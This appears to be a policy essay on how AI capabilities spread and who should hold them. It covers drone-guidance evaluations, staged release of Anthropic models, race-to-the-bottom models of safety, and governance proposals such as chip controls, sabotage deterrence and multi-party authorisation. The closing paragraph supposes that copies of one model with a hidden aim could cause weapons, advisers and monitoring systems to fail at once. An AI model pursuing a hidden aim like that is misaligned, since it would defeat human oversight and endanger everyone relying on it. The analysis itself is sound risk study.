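Kimi K3 is far behind the leading models on the guidance tasks but close to them at dropping a weight on a stationary target. Neither it nor the Claude models could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. The models worked without the internet or human help, so a skilled person using Kimi K3 would probably do better than it did alone. But the simulated world was much simpler than a battlefield.

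Anthropic concludes that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety". The company sells hosted models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, but it published results in which Kimi K3 beat its Sonnet 5 on several tasks. Opus 5 did better at guidance than the Mythos models, although Anthropic had treated the Mythos class as dangerous enough to restrict its release. A policy that restricts only the models with the greatest hacking ability could therefore miss the model best at writing drone software.

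### Why cheaper computing also helps the leaders

Open-weight models spread abilities that somebody else paid to create, but training an equally good model from scratch also gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training software to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more work per dollar and better methods needed less computation.

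"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of gains in compute efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets anyone who spends the same amount as before reach a higher level. Small developers therefore reach the level the leaders used to be at, while the leaders advance further.

The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of about 3.6 a year. An ability that initially cost $100 million would cost about $2.2 million after three years and $175,000 after five. A company that spent $100 million after three years would get what $4.5 billion would have bought at the start.

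The leading developer's head start can protect other people if they have a defense before the dangerous ability spreads. Suppose weaker developers need 12 months to catch up. If the leader takes two months to discover the danger, three to create a remedy and four to get people to install it, people are protected three months before weaker developers catch up. If installation takes nine months, attackers have two months to do damage.

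Pilz and colleagues describe cases where even a long head start helps little. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful, so followers catch up. Dropping a weight on a fixed target seems close to being such a task. Other abilities favour attack so strongly that even a superior model cannot produce a defence, and they fear this may be true of some biological weapons. A leader can also lose its head start suddenly if somebody steals or publishes the model's parameters.

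In direct contests, however, even a small lead can be decisive. An interceptor with slightly better software might regularly defeat an attacking drone, but this would protect only people with enough interceptors nearby.

### What staged release achieved

Anthropic applied this idea of a protective head start in 2026. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a large lead in hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

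The defenders therefore had the model to themselves for about two months. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If competitors followed the trend, Anthropic reserved less than a third of its lead for defenders alone and had to rely on its safeguards for protection after that.

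The results so far are encouraging. Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described for December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model to imitate their answers. But Anthropic selected these cases from those it had detected, and Fable had been public for less than three months. Distillation also weakens staged release, since it can pass abilities to a developer who has no safeguards.

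Staged release suits software because a company can send a repair to millions of computers within days. Cities need physical interceptors to stop drones, and these can't be sent out as quickly, so a few months' warning of a new kind of drone attack would be worth less. Staged release also lets the developer decide who gets protection first. A hospital or a small country outside the programme had to wait, and a less scrupulous company could sell early access to whoever paid most.

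### When more competitors mean less caution

A leader in AI development is useful to everyone else only if it takes time to be careful, and competition may discourage that. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses its level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus caution wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking more risks. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

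A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike one another. The teams' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means ability matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its caution by a tiny amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

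s = μ/(en)

or at full caution if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce caution. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. The table applies the formulas for different kinds of knowledge to teams with moderate enmity (e = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Importance of ability (μ) | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
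|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

In the last row, however, more teams make the race safer. When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

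These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It also counts a safe AI in the hands of a would-be tyrant as a success, so it leaves out the risk of concentrated power. Having fewer teams could lower the chance of an accident but raise the chance that the winner rules permanently.

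In a newer model, too, laboratories race harder when there are more of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each developer gains commercially from being first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint benefit would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an outside scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

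One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only partway to the pace the rule would set. But Gan also finds that ideal open source, with every laboratory publishing each discovery immediately, would slow everyone to that pace, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Real developers, however, publish late and keep some research private. Immediate publication would also help people like the freelancers with their drone swarm, which could speed up the spread of weapons.

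Fear of a shared disaster may not restrain the racers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who both face the danger whoever causes it. The danger therefore doesn't affect their decisions, and they race no matter how large it is.

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe progress of one step and unsafe progress of one and a half. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In a further analysis, participants chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind, but this effect was statistically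 significant in only some versions of the analysis. If this effect is real, a large lead might make the leader more careful and the followers less so.

### Who should hold the most capable models

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country that accepts the coalition's standards. In an earlier essay, he argues that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years. He calls two bills pending in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step towards tighter controls.

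Chips are easier to control than most drone parts, because a leading model needs enormous numbers of them. Despite these controls, Chinese developers have produced models that come close to the leading ones on some tasks.

The most serious difficulty with Amodei's plan is that a lead large enough to defeat an autocracy would also let the leading democracy's government overpower its own citizens. He recognises this danger and would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, perhaps give a court an off-switch, and require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression. But a government with a decisive lead might ignore a court, and its allies would depend on its AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and is not in a country's own interest. Amodei's company would benefit commercially from limits on Chinese competitors, though that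 doesn't make his argument wrong.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to prevent any one state from dominating. Their strategy combines competition, keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, and a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, others would sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. They think such sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers already face this threat.

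This conflicts with Amodei's plan, because China could regard the coalition's lead as such a bid. It also requires each side to judge when a rival's research has gone too far, although the crucial progress may be a secret improvement in software. A state could mistakenly start a war over an ordinary data centre, or act only after copies of the model were running elsewhere. Sabotage is a more credible threat against a few huge projects than against many small ones, so the deterrence depends on keeping possession concentrated.

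Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours a more decentralised approach in *d/acc*. He wants to accelerate technologies, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software, that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, and that central authorities are often the source of danger. He thinks spreading offensive technology would lead to either catastrophe or rule by someone who offered protection.

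The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before anyone can build all the defenses he proposes. Some drone attacks may also stay cheaper than defending against them, however much people invest. Buterin would first make users, developers and operators legally liable for harm, and would support stronger measures if liability wasn't enough.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that limiting AI to a few companies is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They also expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. Someone who uses AI to write fraudulent emails, for instance, still has to get them past filters and bank checks, which defenders can use AI to improve. Resilience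 works well for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it is much less reassuring about a first massacre with thousands of drones, particularly if AI improves faster than governments can buy interceptors.

Forethought worries more about exclusive access, and suggests that developers share their most capable systems with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has abilities that nobody else can match or check. Amodei similarly proposes that anyone facing government legal action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. But sharing gives thieves more targets. If ten organisations each had the parameters and an independent 2% yearly chance of losing them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a year. Hosted access avoids most of that risk, but the host can then cut the others off during a crisis, when they would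 need it most.

International control would bind all developers at once, as Gan's common rule requires. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 falls well short of this because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. A stronger form of international control would put the most capable AI in a single international project. That would end the race among the project's members but also create one holder that nobody outside the project could resist.

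Buterin proposes a version that concentrates less power. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would apply to every chip, so nobody could shut down one country and spare another. The system is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous.

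The three bodies could stop AI but could not use it to rule. Any one of them could halt the world's data centres, by mistake or to extract a favour. If each independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year would be about 79%. Governments would have to agree to the scheme first, and Russia and the United States would not accept even a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could afford the largest data centres, but the rule would have to cover any that later could, or they would have to be stopped in some other way.

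### What carries over from weapons

Supply controls have almost the same limits for AI as for weapons. A shortage of chips limits how many models a country can train and how many copies it can run, just as a shortage of magnets limits how many drones it can build, but it does little against a small group with one copied model. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preventing conquest or domination by a large state than to preventing terrorism.

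Dividing authority may work better for AI than for drones. Approving every drone strike takes time that soldiers may not have, but a company can take weeks over a decision to train or release a model. In both cases, divided authority is weak if one executive or president can replace everyone whose consent the rules require.

The history of weapons is a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last. Armies that fell behind in rifles or drones usually caught up within a few years. AI differs because each generation can help build the next, which Amodei fears could turn a small lead into a runaway one. If he is right, weapons history understates the risk of concentrated control, and waiting for rivals to catch up would be a mistake.

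Ten holders of AI may also be less independent than ten holders of rifles. A tyrant with a rifle faces other people with rifles who decide for themselves when to fire. If all ten holders of AI rely on copies of one model with a hidden aim, their weapons, their advisers and the systems they use to watch one another may all fail at the same time. Spreading possession would then leave them exposed to the model, even though it would protect them from one another.
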